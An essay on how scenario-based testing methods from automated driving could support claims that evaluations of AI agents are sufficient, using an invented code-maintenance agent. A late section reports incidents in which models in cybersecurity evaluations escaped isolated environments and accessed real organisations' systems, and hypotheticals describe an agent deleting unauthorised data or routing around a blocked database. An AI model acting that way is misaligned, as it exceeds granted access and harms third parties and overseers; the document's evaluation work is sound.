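# Arguing that evaluations of long-running AI agents cover enough, with methods from automated driving

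## Scenarios, trajectories and what a coverage claim asserts

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, seeing the results and continuing. Before release, developers run an agent on test tasks, and they or an outside reviewer conclude from the results that it is fit for some use. That conclusion depends on the premise, often unstated, that the tests were enough. Automated driving engineers have argued over the same premise for about a decade. They describe traffic situations by parameters, look for the rare dangerous ones and measure how much of the space of possible situations their tests exercised. Whether their methods can support a similar argument about agents depends first on what "sufficient" means. The word has at least three meanings, and an evaluation can be sufficient in one sense but not in another.

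### An agent and its trajectory

A company might use a software-maintenance agent to work through tickets, which are written requests for changes to its code. In one ticket, a developer asks for a newer version of a date-handling library. The agent lists the files in the repository, opens the one that records library versions and changes a number. It runs the test suite, and 3 of 412 tests fail. It opens the failing code, finds that the new library has renamed a function, corrects the calls to it and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the agent submits the change with a short summary. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its outputs, actions and observations in one such run. This trajectory has eight actions, while long-horizon tasks take an agent dozens to thousands of dependent steps.

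The tester sets the scenario: the starting state, the task, the tools and the behaviour of other parties. The tester doesn't choose the trajectory, because each action affects what the agent sees next. The model usually also samples its outputs with some randomness, so the same ticket can produce a different trajectory in another run. Suppose that in a second run the agent reacts to the three failures by clearing old records out of the database that the tests use. This step in the trajectory is harmless if the configuration file, which is part of the scenario, points to a test database. If someone has left the file pointing to the live database, the agent deletes customer data, even though the ticket was about dates.

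Driving researchers took some time to make the same distinction. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual definition of a fully specified scenario left it unclear whether the term meant the starting conditions or the sequence of scenes that followed. The paper separates the specification, which exists before the run, from the sequence, which exists only after it. If every vehicle follows a fixed deterministic model, the specification yields exactly one sequence. An agent that samples its outputs can follow many trajectories from the same specification, so one clean run is weaker evidence of how it behaves under that specification.

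### From test miles to scenarios

Makers of driver-assistance systems traditionally showed that their products were safe by driving many test kilometres on proving grounds and public roads. For cars that take over the driving, estimates of the distance needed run to billions of miles. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) considered this approach no longer economically acceptable for such cars and proposed deliberately varying the test situations instead.

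Much of the saving comes from leaving out uneventful driving. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) observes that nothing of note happens for long stretches of a typical motorway journey. A scenario-based test programme can skip those stretches, along with common situations that carry no information. In the experience of Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, a scenario lasts around ten seconds. Simulation also lets testers stage situations that would be irresponsible to try on a road, such as a pedestrian crossing close in front of the car (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*). The analogy with agents is limited because traffic scenarios are so short. They end before many decisions have accumulated, while an agent's maintenance run may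 go wrong at step 300 because of something the agent did at step 12.

Menzel and colleagues also introduced three levels of description, which researchers still use. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario describes it with parameters, each with a range and optionally a probability distribution over that range. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, and only concrete scenarios can be run.

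A cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead, shows how the levels relate. The numbers in the middle column below come from tests of a simulated automated car in *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Engineers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. The right-hand column is an invented counterpart for the maintenance agent.

| Level | Cut-in on a motorway | Maintenance ticket |
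|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car in the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it | A library upgrade breaks some tests |
| Logical | Ego vehicle at 30 m/s; other car at 20–30 m/s, starting 30–110 m ahead; lane change takes 2–3 s | 10–2,000 files; 1–40 broken tests; configuration points to the test or the live database |
| Concrete | Ego vehicle at 30 m/s; other car at 23.53 m/s, starting 31.48 m ahead; lane change takes 2.96 s | 240 files; 3 broken tests; live database |

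In the concrete cut-in, the other car starts its lane change after three seconds. If both cars hold their speed until then, the distance between them shrinks to about 12 m. Wu and colleagues classed this case as hazardous, along with a rather different one in which the other car started 48.72 m ahead at 20.03 m/s and changed lanes in 2.02 s. Both were hazardous because the automated car began to brake only when the other had almost finished changing lanes.

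*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), using a definition from an international safety standard, describes a test case as a concrete scenario with pass and fail criteria. Testers choose different criteria. *SimFusion* (2026) counts a cut-in as a failure when the time to collision (the time until the cars would hit each other at their present course and speed) drops below 0.5 s. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) sets one of its limits at 1 s. A run whose lowest time to collision is 0.7 s passes under the first criterion and fails under the second.

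Choosing single values from the ranges can also produce an unmanageable number of scenarios, because each added parameter multiplies the number of possible tests. This is called combinatorial explosion. Thirty values for each of the three varying parameters in the cut-in make 27,000 concrete scenarios, and a fourth parameter with thirty values would make 810,000. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), two speeds, a distance and an acceleration gave 60,480 scenarios. An agent's scenarios have many more parameters, and some, like the wording of a ticket, have no natural range to divide.

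### Coverage claims

Nobody can run every possible test, so a developer who calls an evaluation sufficient must be claiming something weaker. One possibility is a coverage claim, meaning that the tests exercised every item in a defined set, such as every ticket type on a list or every cell of a grid over the parameter ranges. Such a claim can be true regardless of the test results or how rarely the items occur.

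To infer safety from coverage, a tester has to assume that a system that passes a test would also pass similar, untested ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined two assumptions behind this inference. Rationality means that an autopilot that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. Determinacy means that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from a starting state would also complete it from every intermediate state. They tested eight openly available autopilots, and most did not satisfy these properties. There is little reason to expect an AI agent to satisfy them better if its behaviour varies between identical runs.

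The list can also be incomplete. Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests exercised, while completeness is whether that set contains everything that occurs in use. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) extracted 136 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways, all with the ego vehicle travelling below 70 km/h. Eight of them started less than 5 m away. Wu and colleagues' lower limit of 30 m is reasonable for the much faster traffic they simulated, but a tester who applied it to slow traffic could fill every cell of the grid without testing any of those eight cases.

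The choice of parameters affects how much evidence a covered cell provides. De Gelder and Op den Camp took 362 cut-ins from the same recordings and simulated each at ten following distances with four driver models. They then replaced the recorded movements with simplified, parameterised ones and compared the results. Simplifying the lane change to an instantaneous jump generally produced many failures that did not occur with the recorded movements, because the ego vehicle had less time to react. Adding the other car's acceleration as a parameter brought the results closer to those from the recorded movements. They recommend that regulators require a justification of the parameters, which seems at least as necessary for agents, since there is no agreed set to start from.

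### Rate claims

A rate claim says that the probability of a run ending in failure in actual use is below a stated number. Unlike a coverage claim, it requires the exposure distribution, meaning how often each scenario occurs in practice. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to estimate the risk of an automated vehicle. The method multiplies exposure, the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences for each scenario, then adds up the products over all scenarios within the operating domain, the conditions under which the system is supposed to work.

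The weighting can place the highest risk away from the most dangerous situations. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018) gives an illustrative risk surface for a cut-in, plotted against the gap between the cars and their difference in speed. The risk peaks at a gap of about 9 m and a speed difference of about 4 m/s, away from the smallest gaps, because drivers seldom produce the most dangerous combinations.

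For the same reason, the failure rate on a test suite is usually a poor estimate of the failure rate in use. Testers tend to pick difficult scenarios, and Op den Camp and de Gelder advise including common ones too, to learn how the system performs across its whole domain. If an agent fails on 5% of a set of hard tickets, its failure rate in ordinary work could be far lower, or it could be higher if the set leaves out a common kind of ticket. Riedmaier and colleagues consider getting from verdicts on single scenarios to a statistical statement about safety one of the key challenges of the approach. One tool for this is importance sampling, in which testers draw scenarios from an altered distribution where failures are common, then reweight the results to estimate the true rate.

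### Search claims

The remaining meaning of "sufficient" is that somebody tried hard to make the system fail and did not succeed. Falsification uses optimisation to search for any scenario or trajectory that violates a requirement, and a search claim is the claim that such a search found none.

The strength of this evidence depends on how well the search finds failures that do exist. Wu and colleagues could check theirs because they had also run the full grid of 27,000 simulations to locate the hazardous cut-ins. Their search stopped after 2,750 simulations, having marked out a hazardous region that closely matched the one from the grid. If it had found nothing, that would have been decent evidence that no region of similar size existed for that simulated car within those ranges, but no evidence about what lay outside them. A search claim is also hard to interpret without figures for the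 effort spent, such as those for the cut-in search in *SimFusion*, which evolved a population of 15 scenarios for two and a half hours.

Riedmaier and colleagues point out that passing every ordinary test, or finding no counterexample through falsification, does not guarantee safety across the operating domain. Formal verification could provide that guarantee through a mathematical proof, but in their assessment it did not yet scale to systems this complex.

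### How the claims come apart

None of these claims implies another, as the example of the maintenance agent shows. Suppose that 60% of its tickets are library upgrades, 39% are bug fixes and 1% are database migrations, which change how a database stores its records. A run fails if the agent deletes data nobody asked it to delete, and the company will accept at most one failure in 1,000 runs.

Suppose the testers first run ten tickets of each type and see no failure. The coverage claim is true, because they have tested every type on the list. But if the agent deletes data in one bug fix out of a hundred, ten bug fixes in a row will still go well about 90% of the time. In use, the agent fails in 0.39 × 0.01, or about 4 in 1,000 runs, which is four times the limit. A search that keeps rewording bug reports soon finds one that makes the agent fail, so the search claim is false too.

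Suppose instead that the agent deletes data always and only when it runs a migration with a configuration file that points to the live database. One ticket in 5,000 fits this description, so the failure rate is 0.2 in 1,000 and the rate claim is true by a wide margin. But the coverage claim is false, because the testers never ran a migration. Any search that is allowed to edit the configuration file finds the failure almost immediately.

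In the last variant, a search tests the agent on upgrades and bug fixes in 20,000 simulated runs and finds no failures, because the agent handles both correctly. The search claim is true, but the coverage claim is false because nobody built a simulated database, so no test included migrations. This agent deletes data in one in five migrations, which comes to 0.01 × 0.2, or 2 failures in 1,000 runs, twice what the company accepts. How much the gap matters depends on whether the company intends to give the agent migrations, which testing can't determine.

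## Defining the agent, its operating domain and the failure

The company decides whether the maintenance agent will handle migrations, and its testers need that decision in writing before they choose any tests. They also need an exact description of the agent, and a definition of failure clear enough that two people who read the same record of a run reach the same verdict. Until the testers have all three, a coverage, rate or search claim has no definite meaning.

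### The system under test

The model is only one part of an agent. Developers also write its instructions, connect its tools, set the permissions of its account and cap the number of steps, and a failure can come from any of these. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers of a Vietnamese bank against a United Nations sanctions list. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a misconfigured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names, an error that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

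Tuan and Sanyal propose a safety certificate that covers one version of an agent, and they distinguish four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person approves every action in advance, and at the highest, the agent acts alone within its limits and reports afterwards. A reviewer who reads each command will stop some bad deletions, so results from one level are weak evidence about another.

In the running example, the company fixes one model version, one set of instructions and four tools, which read files, edit files, run commands and query databases. The agent acts without approval but can ask questions of the developer who wrote the ticket. It can make up to 200 tool calls in a run. This limit matters because the agent stops at call 200 whatever it is doing, and it may have emptied an old table without yet filling the new one. With a limit of 250, it would finish more migrations but also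 have 50 more calls in which to do damage. After such a change, the company would have to repeat at least part of the evaluation.

### How engineers write a driving domain

Engineers who work on automated driving call the operating domain the operational design domain, or ODD. The standard definition, which Wiesbrock (2026) quotes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, includes the environment, the geography, the time of day and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

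A common way to organise these conditions comes from the German research project PEGASUS. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes its six layers: road geometry; road furniture and traffic rules; temporary changes such as roadworks; moving objects; environmental conditions; and digital information. For each layer, engineers state what the system can accept. A motorway system might accept two to four lanes, speeds up to 130 km/h and rain, but no snow or roadworks.

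Ranges like these are easier to define than the relations between parameters, such as how a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ranges from relations and describes some relations, such as those that depend on the weather, as almost impossible to define in advance.

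An ODD also does not specify what the vehicle must be able to do, so Shinde and colleagues add behavioural competencies, each of which combines an action, its conditions and a criterion for success. One example is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. Similarly, a company that adds migrations to its agent's domain still has to define what counts as a successful migration.

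### Proposals for other AI systems

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that most assessments examined general properties of a model, and that without a stated domain, a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

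Khlaaf's version has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data and money. Assessors list the hazards for each combination. For the maintenance agent, they might combine software development, a customer whose records the company stores, the command line and customer data, and list deleted records as a hazard. But the categories have no ranges, so they don't determine whether a repository of 5,000 files is inside the domain. Khlaaf also treats the likelihood of each hazard as outside the paper's scope, so a rate claim would lack its most important input.

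Tuan and Sanyal's "operational envelope" is more precise. It lists the actions an agent may take, the subject areas it may work in, the properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply and the level of autonomy. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction or file a report but may not approve a loan, and it must never tell a customer about a report on them. A run complies if every step satisfies every condition, and a program can largely check this.

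A step-by-step check can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Deleting a table is reversible while a backup exists, and deleting an old backup is harmless while the table exists. An agent that does both destroys the data, and the check catches this only if the recorded state shows whether the other copy still exists. The envelope also doesn't specify how often the situations in it occur, and defining it does not guarantee that tests cover all of them. In Tuan and Sanyal's pilot, scenarios generated from a structured description of each industry covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements.

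*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as a certified set of states of the world, covering physical surroundings as well as matters of authority and privacy. A separate setting controls how much freedom the agent has in the current state, including which tools it may use and how many steps it may take before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. It skips one that is off limits during a clinical procedure, and it may use a dim corridor only below a set speed. Bensalem and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to keep such guarantees valid when conditions drift away from the certified ones.

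They also argue that testing alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses demand, because nobody can list every possible failure of an agent at design time. A claim about a single failure event partly avoids this objection, because testers only have to recognise the outcome, however the agent reaches it. But the agent may still reach it in a way they never tested.

Wiesbrock supplies the frequencies that these proposals lack, and uses an image classifier that gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right to show why they matter. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while reversing the proportions gives 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. A tester who knows this ratio can correct either figure by reweighting the results.

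For a larger domain, Wiesbrock divides the possible situations into classes and gives each class a probability. Analysts specify how often each property occurs and how properties depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the combined probabilities. The detailed example is automatic train operation, where the properties describe the weather, track and signals. Analysts should keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, though Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically. It would be even harder for an agent, because two tickets in the same class may differ only in their wording and still have different failure rates.

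Christensen and colleagues start from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition adds to the score of the conditions near it, and every condition whose score reaches a threshold counts as inside the domain. They tested this method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But at the calibrated threshold, it recovered only 59% of the points inside the true domain for one system and 46% for the other, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the true domains.

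The resulting domain shows where data are dense, which Christensen and colleagues distinguish from where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and leaves out safe ones that were not. Their method also requires numerical parameters, so a company could apply it to the repository sizes in its ticket logs, but hardly to the ambiguity of a request. Because the method merges near-identical records before it draws the boundary, the boundary does not show how often any condition occurs.

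### The running example in ten parameters

The table describes the maintenance agent's domain by ten parameters with four values each. Hostile text is text that somebody has planted to divert the agent from its task.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Ticket type | Library upgrade; bug fix; migration that only adds to the database; migration that removes or rewrites parts of it |
| Repository size | 10–50 files; 51–200; 201–800; 801–2,000 |
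| Tests failing after the first edit | 0; 1–3; 4–10; 11–40 |
| Ambiguity of the request | Exact instructions; clear goal only; two plausible readings; conflict with the documentation |
| Database permission | None; read only; write to test databases; write to all databases |
| Database in the configuration file | Empty test database; test database shared with other teams; copy of customer data; live database |
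| Backups | Continuous; nightly; nightly but within the agent's reach; none |
| Faulty tool output | None; cut off; out of date; false report of success |
| Hostile text in files | None; in a code comment; in documentation; in an installed library |
| Other people | Answer questions promptly; don't answer; answer wrongly; edit the same files during the run |

Permissions are part of the agent's definition, but teams in this company grant different levels. The definition therefore specifies the highest level, and the parameter records the level granted in each run.

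The library upgrade described earlier, with 240 files, three broken tests and a live database, specifies four of the ten parameters. The other six can determine whether the run ends well. Two of them, the backups and the database permission, determine whether a deletion can do lasting harm.

The ten parameters have more than a million combinations, but some make no sense. The company would not assign a migration to an agent without database access, so a rule should exclude that pair. Multiplying frequencies to estimate how often two conditions occur together can also give the wrong answer, because the conditions may not be independent. If 1% of tickets are migrations and 5% concern databases without backups, multiplying gives one ticket in 2,000 with both, but a company that requires backups before every migration would see none.

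### The failure event

A run of the maintenance agent fails if the agent irreversibly deletes data that nobody authorised it to delete. Overwriting data counts as deleting it. Authorisation must come from the ticket or a written company policy, and access rights that make the deletion possible are not enough. A deletion is irreversible if the company cannot restore all of the data from the remaining copies.

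Suppose the agent deletes 500 records from the live database at four in the afternoon without authorisation, and the last backup ran at two in the morning. The run is a failure if 20 of those records arrived during the day, because the backup does not contain them. If the backup contains all 500 in their current form, the testers should log the run as a near miss instead, because the same action would be a failure in a scenario without backups.

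The definition of failure also needs a rule about timing. An agent might finish its run in the afternoon after scheduling a clean-up job for midnight. The company decides to count any deletion the agent set in motion, so the testers watch the databases for a day after each run. They have to record the state of the databases and backups as well as the agent's outputs. An automated judge that reads only the agent's closing summary could easily miss the midnight job.

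The failure event doesn't measure whether the agent is useful, and an agent that does nothing will never trigger it. Khlaaf makes the same distinction for cars, between system requirements and safety requirements. A system requirement might be to move into the correct lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². The company needs a separate target for completed tickets, or its developers could meet the safety target by making the agent refuse most of its work.

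### Where the two domains differ

Several features of traffic that help driving engineers are weaker or missing in the maintenance agent's domain.

| | Driving | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what can happen next | A car at 30 m/s moves 3 m in a tenth of a second | One command can empty a database of any size |
| Parameters | Shared models such as the six layers | Each tester chooses them |
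| Exposure data | Recordings of real traffic | Ticket logs, usually private |
| Stability | Roads and vehicles change over years | Tools, libraries and requests can change within weeks |
| Effect of the system's own actions | Over about ten seconds | Over as many as 200 tool calls |

A driving test is informative about similar situations mainly because of physical limits. If the other car starts its cut-in one metre further ahead, the outcome will often be much the same, and the hazardous cases Wu and colleagues found formed a region that a search could mark out. By contrast, the agent's configuration file either points to the live database or doesn't, with no intermediate value to warn testers. They can interpolate between repository sizes, with some risk, but they have to test each database setting separately.

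Exposure data may be easier to collect for agents than for automated vehicles. Researchers had to fly drones over motorways to record cut-ins, whereas a company can log every ticket automatically. But logs from before the agent was deployed can differ from the work it receives. Developers may write shorter tickets for an agent than for a colleague, and may give it riskier work after it has performed well for a few months. The exposure distribution then depends partly on the agent's own performance.

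How hard the domain is to describe depends on the agent's tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, such as those that operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, from domain-specific ones, such as an airline agent that can only look up and refund tickets. Somebody could plausibly describe the airline agent's domain completely. The maintenance agent has a narrow job, but it can use its command line to do almost anything its account permits.

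The last row of the table probably causes the most trouble. A car also affects what happens to it, since the driver behind reacts when it brakes, but an agent's effects have much longer to build up because it changes files and databases that it will encounter later in the run. Suppose the agent misreads a truncated test report at call 40 and writes its wrong conclusion into the documentation. At call 120 it opens the same file, treats the note as fact and deletes a table that the note describes as unused.

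The ten parameters describe only the situation before the first call. Testers who ran every combination in the table would cover the starting conditions but an unknown share of the situations that the agent creates for itself.

### Agents outside their assumed domain

In the summer of 2026, several disclosures showed that an agent can entirely leave the domain its testers intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) summarises one by OpenAI, whose models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that, across six of them, its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, and believed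 this themselves, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In five of the six runs, the models turned to outside systems after they had trouble reaching the intended target.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but, according to the legal news service Out-Law, had not explicitly told them what it prohibited there. By contrast, OpenAI had a boundary that failed, and Anthropic had none, although everyone involved relied on there being one.

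These figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because Anthropic and AISI had asked the agents to break into computers, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's six runs are not comparable with AISI's ten, because Anthropic's total spans many different tests. A maintenance agent has far less reason to look for a way into other systems, but it may still look for another route when something blocks it. For example, if the testers' simulated database stops responding, the agent may search the repository for another one and find the address of the live database.

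The testers can check the boundary by trying to reach forbidden systems from the agent's account before the first run. Anthropic lists this kind of check and live monitoring of the logs among the measures that would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. The company also has to decide how to count a run that crosses the boundary anyway. Bensalem and colleagues hold that execution outside the ODD invalidates every guarantee that depends on the ODD. Suppose monitoring stops 12 of 1,000 runs because the agent contacted a system not on its list, and the other 988 end without a failure. If the company drops the 12, its result applies only to runs in which the agent stays inside the domain, and the agent left the domain in 1.2% of the 1,000 runs. The cautious choice is to count all 12 as failures.

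## Choosing tests when the combinations cannot all be run

The maintenance agent's ten parameters, with four values each, give 4^10 = 1,048,576 starting scenarios. If a run takes ten minutes, running each scenario once would take one machine about 20 years, or a hundred machines 73 days. A rich company could pay for that once, but it would have to pay again for every new version of the agent, and one run per scenario would not be enough. Driving engineers have the same problem. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on the search for dangerous scenarios. It calls the number of possible driving scenarios "virtually infinite" and lists the explosion of the scenario space among the field's open issues.

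The numbers get much larger once the agent starts to act. Suppose a tester sorts everything the agent can do into ten action types, such as reading a file, editing a file, running the tests and querying a database. The agent picks one type at each of its 200 calls, so there are up to 10^200 possible sequences for a full-length run. Most of them make no sense and the agent would never produce them, but nobody has a list of the rest.

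The ten parameters describe only the start of a run, so testers can't use them to select a situation that arises later. For example, no parameter value specifies that the agent is connected to the live database with a migration half finished. To see how the agent behaves in that situation, a tester can only choose starts that make it likely, or build it by hand and start the agent from there.

### Covering arrays

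Software engineers have a well-developed method for choosing the starting scenarios, called a covering array. It is a table with one row per test and one column per parameter. It gives t-way coverage if, for every set of t parameters, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. With t = 2, every pair of values from two different parameters appears in at least one row. The table can be short because each row covers many pairs at once.

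Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations, but five tests can cover every combination of any two conditions. The pattern below is from *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026), and the conditions are from the running example.

| Test | Live database | No backup | False tool output | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes |
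| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no |

For any two columns, test 1 covers yes–yes, one other test covers yes–no, another covers no–yes, and the remaining two cover no–no. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover every pair.

The same table has a gap that matters for agents. A live database without a backup occurs only in test 1, which also contains hostile text. If the agent notices the hostile text and stops work before deleting anything, the testers record a pass. None of the five tests combines the three values the deletion needs: a live database, no backup and no hostile text.

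In the full example, the ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 value pairs to cover. The parameters also form 120 triples, each with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, so there are 7,680 value triples. Each test covers 45 value pairs and 120 value triples. Even if no two tests covered the same combination, the testers would need 720 / 45 = 16 tests for the pairs and 7,680 / 120 = 64 for the triples.

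Ten parameters are too many for these minimums to be achievable. In the tables that Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, compiled, arrays of 16 tests exist for up to five four-valued parameters, and arrays of 64 for up to six. For ten parameters, they give these sizes:

| Coverage | Value combinations to cover | Simple lower bound | Smallest array known in 2010 |
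|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 720 | 16 | 24 |
| 3-way | 7,680 | 64 | 112 |
| 4-way | 53,760 | 256 | 508 |
| 5-way | 258,048 | 1,024 | 2,044 |
| 6-way | 860,160 | 4,096 | 11,197 |

Adding parameters usually requires fewer extra tests than adding values to each parameter. Going from ten four-valued parameters to thirteen raises the smallest known 2-way array from 24 tests to 25, whereas giving each of the ten parameters eight values raises it to 72. Testers who suspect that something matters can therefore usually add it as a parameter without needing many more tests, as long as they give it only a few values.

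Rules that exclude combinations make the array harder to construct. The rule against migrations without database access removes two of the 720 pairs, one for each kind of migration. The testers can't simply delete a test that contains a forbidden pair, because it may be the only test with some of its other 44 pairs. Serra and colleagues note that even for yes-or-no parameters, forbidden pairs make finding the smallest array NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Testers can accept an array that is slightly larger than necessary.

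The array is a useful but modest improvement on random selection. If the testers drew 112 starting scenarios at random, with every value equally likely, each draw would contain a given triple with probability 1/64, and the 112 together would cover about 83% of the triples. The array covers all of them. Its results don't give the agent's failure rate in real work, because roughly half of the tests would be migrations, which make up only 1% of that work.

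### The low-order interaction rule

A 3-way array is enough only if no failure needs more than three conditions at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data to see how many conditions each failure needed. A single condition triggered about two thirds of the failures, one or two triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98%. They also drew on earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of documented failures needed one or two conditions and none needed more than six.

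The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn did much of this work, calls the pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they don't guarantee finding every defect. More recent work supports the practice for ordinary software. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They found that the share of value combinations a suite covers, which testers can compute afterwards, is a valid predictor of how well the suite detects faults.

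The fault data probably overrepresent simple failures. Only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical records had enough detail to count the conditions involved. A failure that needs seven conditions is rare, and when one occurs, investigators may never identify all seven.

A more basic doubt is whether the rule should hold for a learned model at all. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, compares the distribution of faults with the number of conditions in the branches of written code, using 7,685 expressions from aircraft software. The two look alike, which suggests that the rule holds because programmers rarely write a branch that depends on more than a few conditions, so a few conditions are enough to reach a faulty one. An AI model has no such branches, and its next action can depend on all the text in its input. The rule is more plausible for the software around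 the model, such as the tools, permission checks and backup scripts, since people wrote that code in the ordinary way or another model wrote it in much the same style.

The Remote Agent, which NASA flew on its Deep Space 1 spacecraft, is the closest thing to an AI agent in the evidence that Kuhn and colleagues assembled. It was software that planned spacecraft operations without human intervention. Tests of all pairs found over 80% of the bugs that concerned the correctness of plans or the search for a feasible one, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. The study did not establish how many conditions had to combine to trigger the remaining bugs. The Remote Agent was also an expert system with no learned model.

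*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) distorts the inputs to image and text classifiers, for example by blurring, scaling or changing the contrast of an image, at up to five levels of severity. Three kinds of distortion at five levels each give 216 combinations, counting zero as a level, and 125 of these use all three kinds. The method runs only the tests with one or two distortions and predicts the rest. If the distortions acted independently, the accuracies could simply be multiplied. A classifier that gets 90%, 80% and 70% right under three separate distortions would then get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right under all three. Because distortions often interact, the method instead uses a statistical model trained on the results for one and two distortions. On five classification tasks, it predicted average accuracy under three and four distortions with an error below 7% and reduced computation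 by 60–80%.

That is evidence that simple combinations carry information about complex ones in learned systems, but it falls short of what the company needs. An average can be nearly right even when a few combinations fail badly, and an error of several percentage points is far larger than a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs. A classifier's task also ends once it labels an input, so its mistakes can't affect later steps as an agent's can.

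The maintenance agent's failure event, an irreversible deletion of customer data, typically happens only when the agent is working on the live database, has permission to write to it, a gap exists in the backups and something prompts the agent to delete. The 24 tests of the 2-way array can contain at most 24 of the 64 combinations of database, permission level and backup state. Because the testers log near misses, a test can reveal a dangerous deletion even where a backup exists, so it needs fewer conditions. If they also log attempts that the permission system blocked, the test doesn't need the right permission level either. This works as long as the agent doesn't behave more carefully when it can see that no backup exists.

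Covering arrays also assume that a faulty combination fails every time it is run, which is a harmless assumption for most software but false for agents. The company decides to run each of the 112 tests in the 3-way array ten times, for a total of 1,120 runs. If some triple of starting values leads the agent to delete data in one run out of five, ten runs will include a failure about 89% of the time. If it does so in only one run out of a hundred, ten runs will usually miss the failure, as with the rare bug-fix failure described earlier, even though the array formally covers the triple in both cases.

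### The order of events

The method Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2004 requires that the software's behaviour not depend on complex sequences of events, but an agent's behaviour plainly does. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to the order of events by using sequence covering arrays. A sequence covering array is a set of event orderings that together include every possible order of any t events, with other events allowed in between.

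Four things might happen during a maintenance run: (a) the nightly backup runs, (b) a colleague edits a file, (c) a tool's output arrives cut off, and (d) the developer changes the request. They can happen in 24 orders, but six of these (adbc, bacd, bdca, cabd, cdba and dacb) cover every order of any three events. Removing d, for instance, leaves abc, bac, bca, cab, cba and acb, which are all the possible orders of a, b and c. The reduction is greater when there are more events. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, ten events have 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three events and 72 cover every order of any four.

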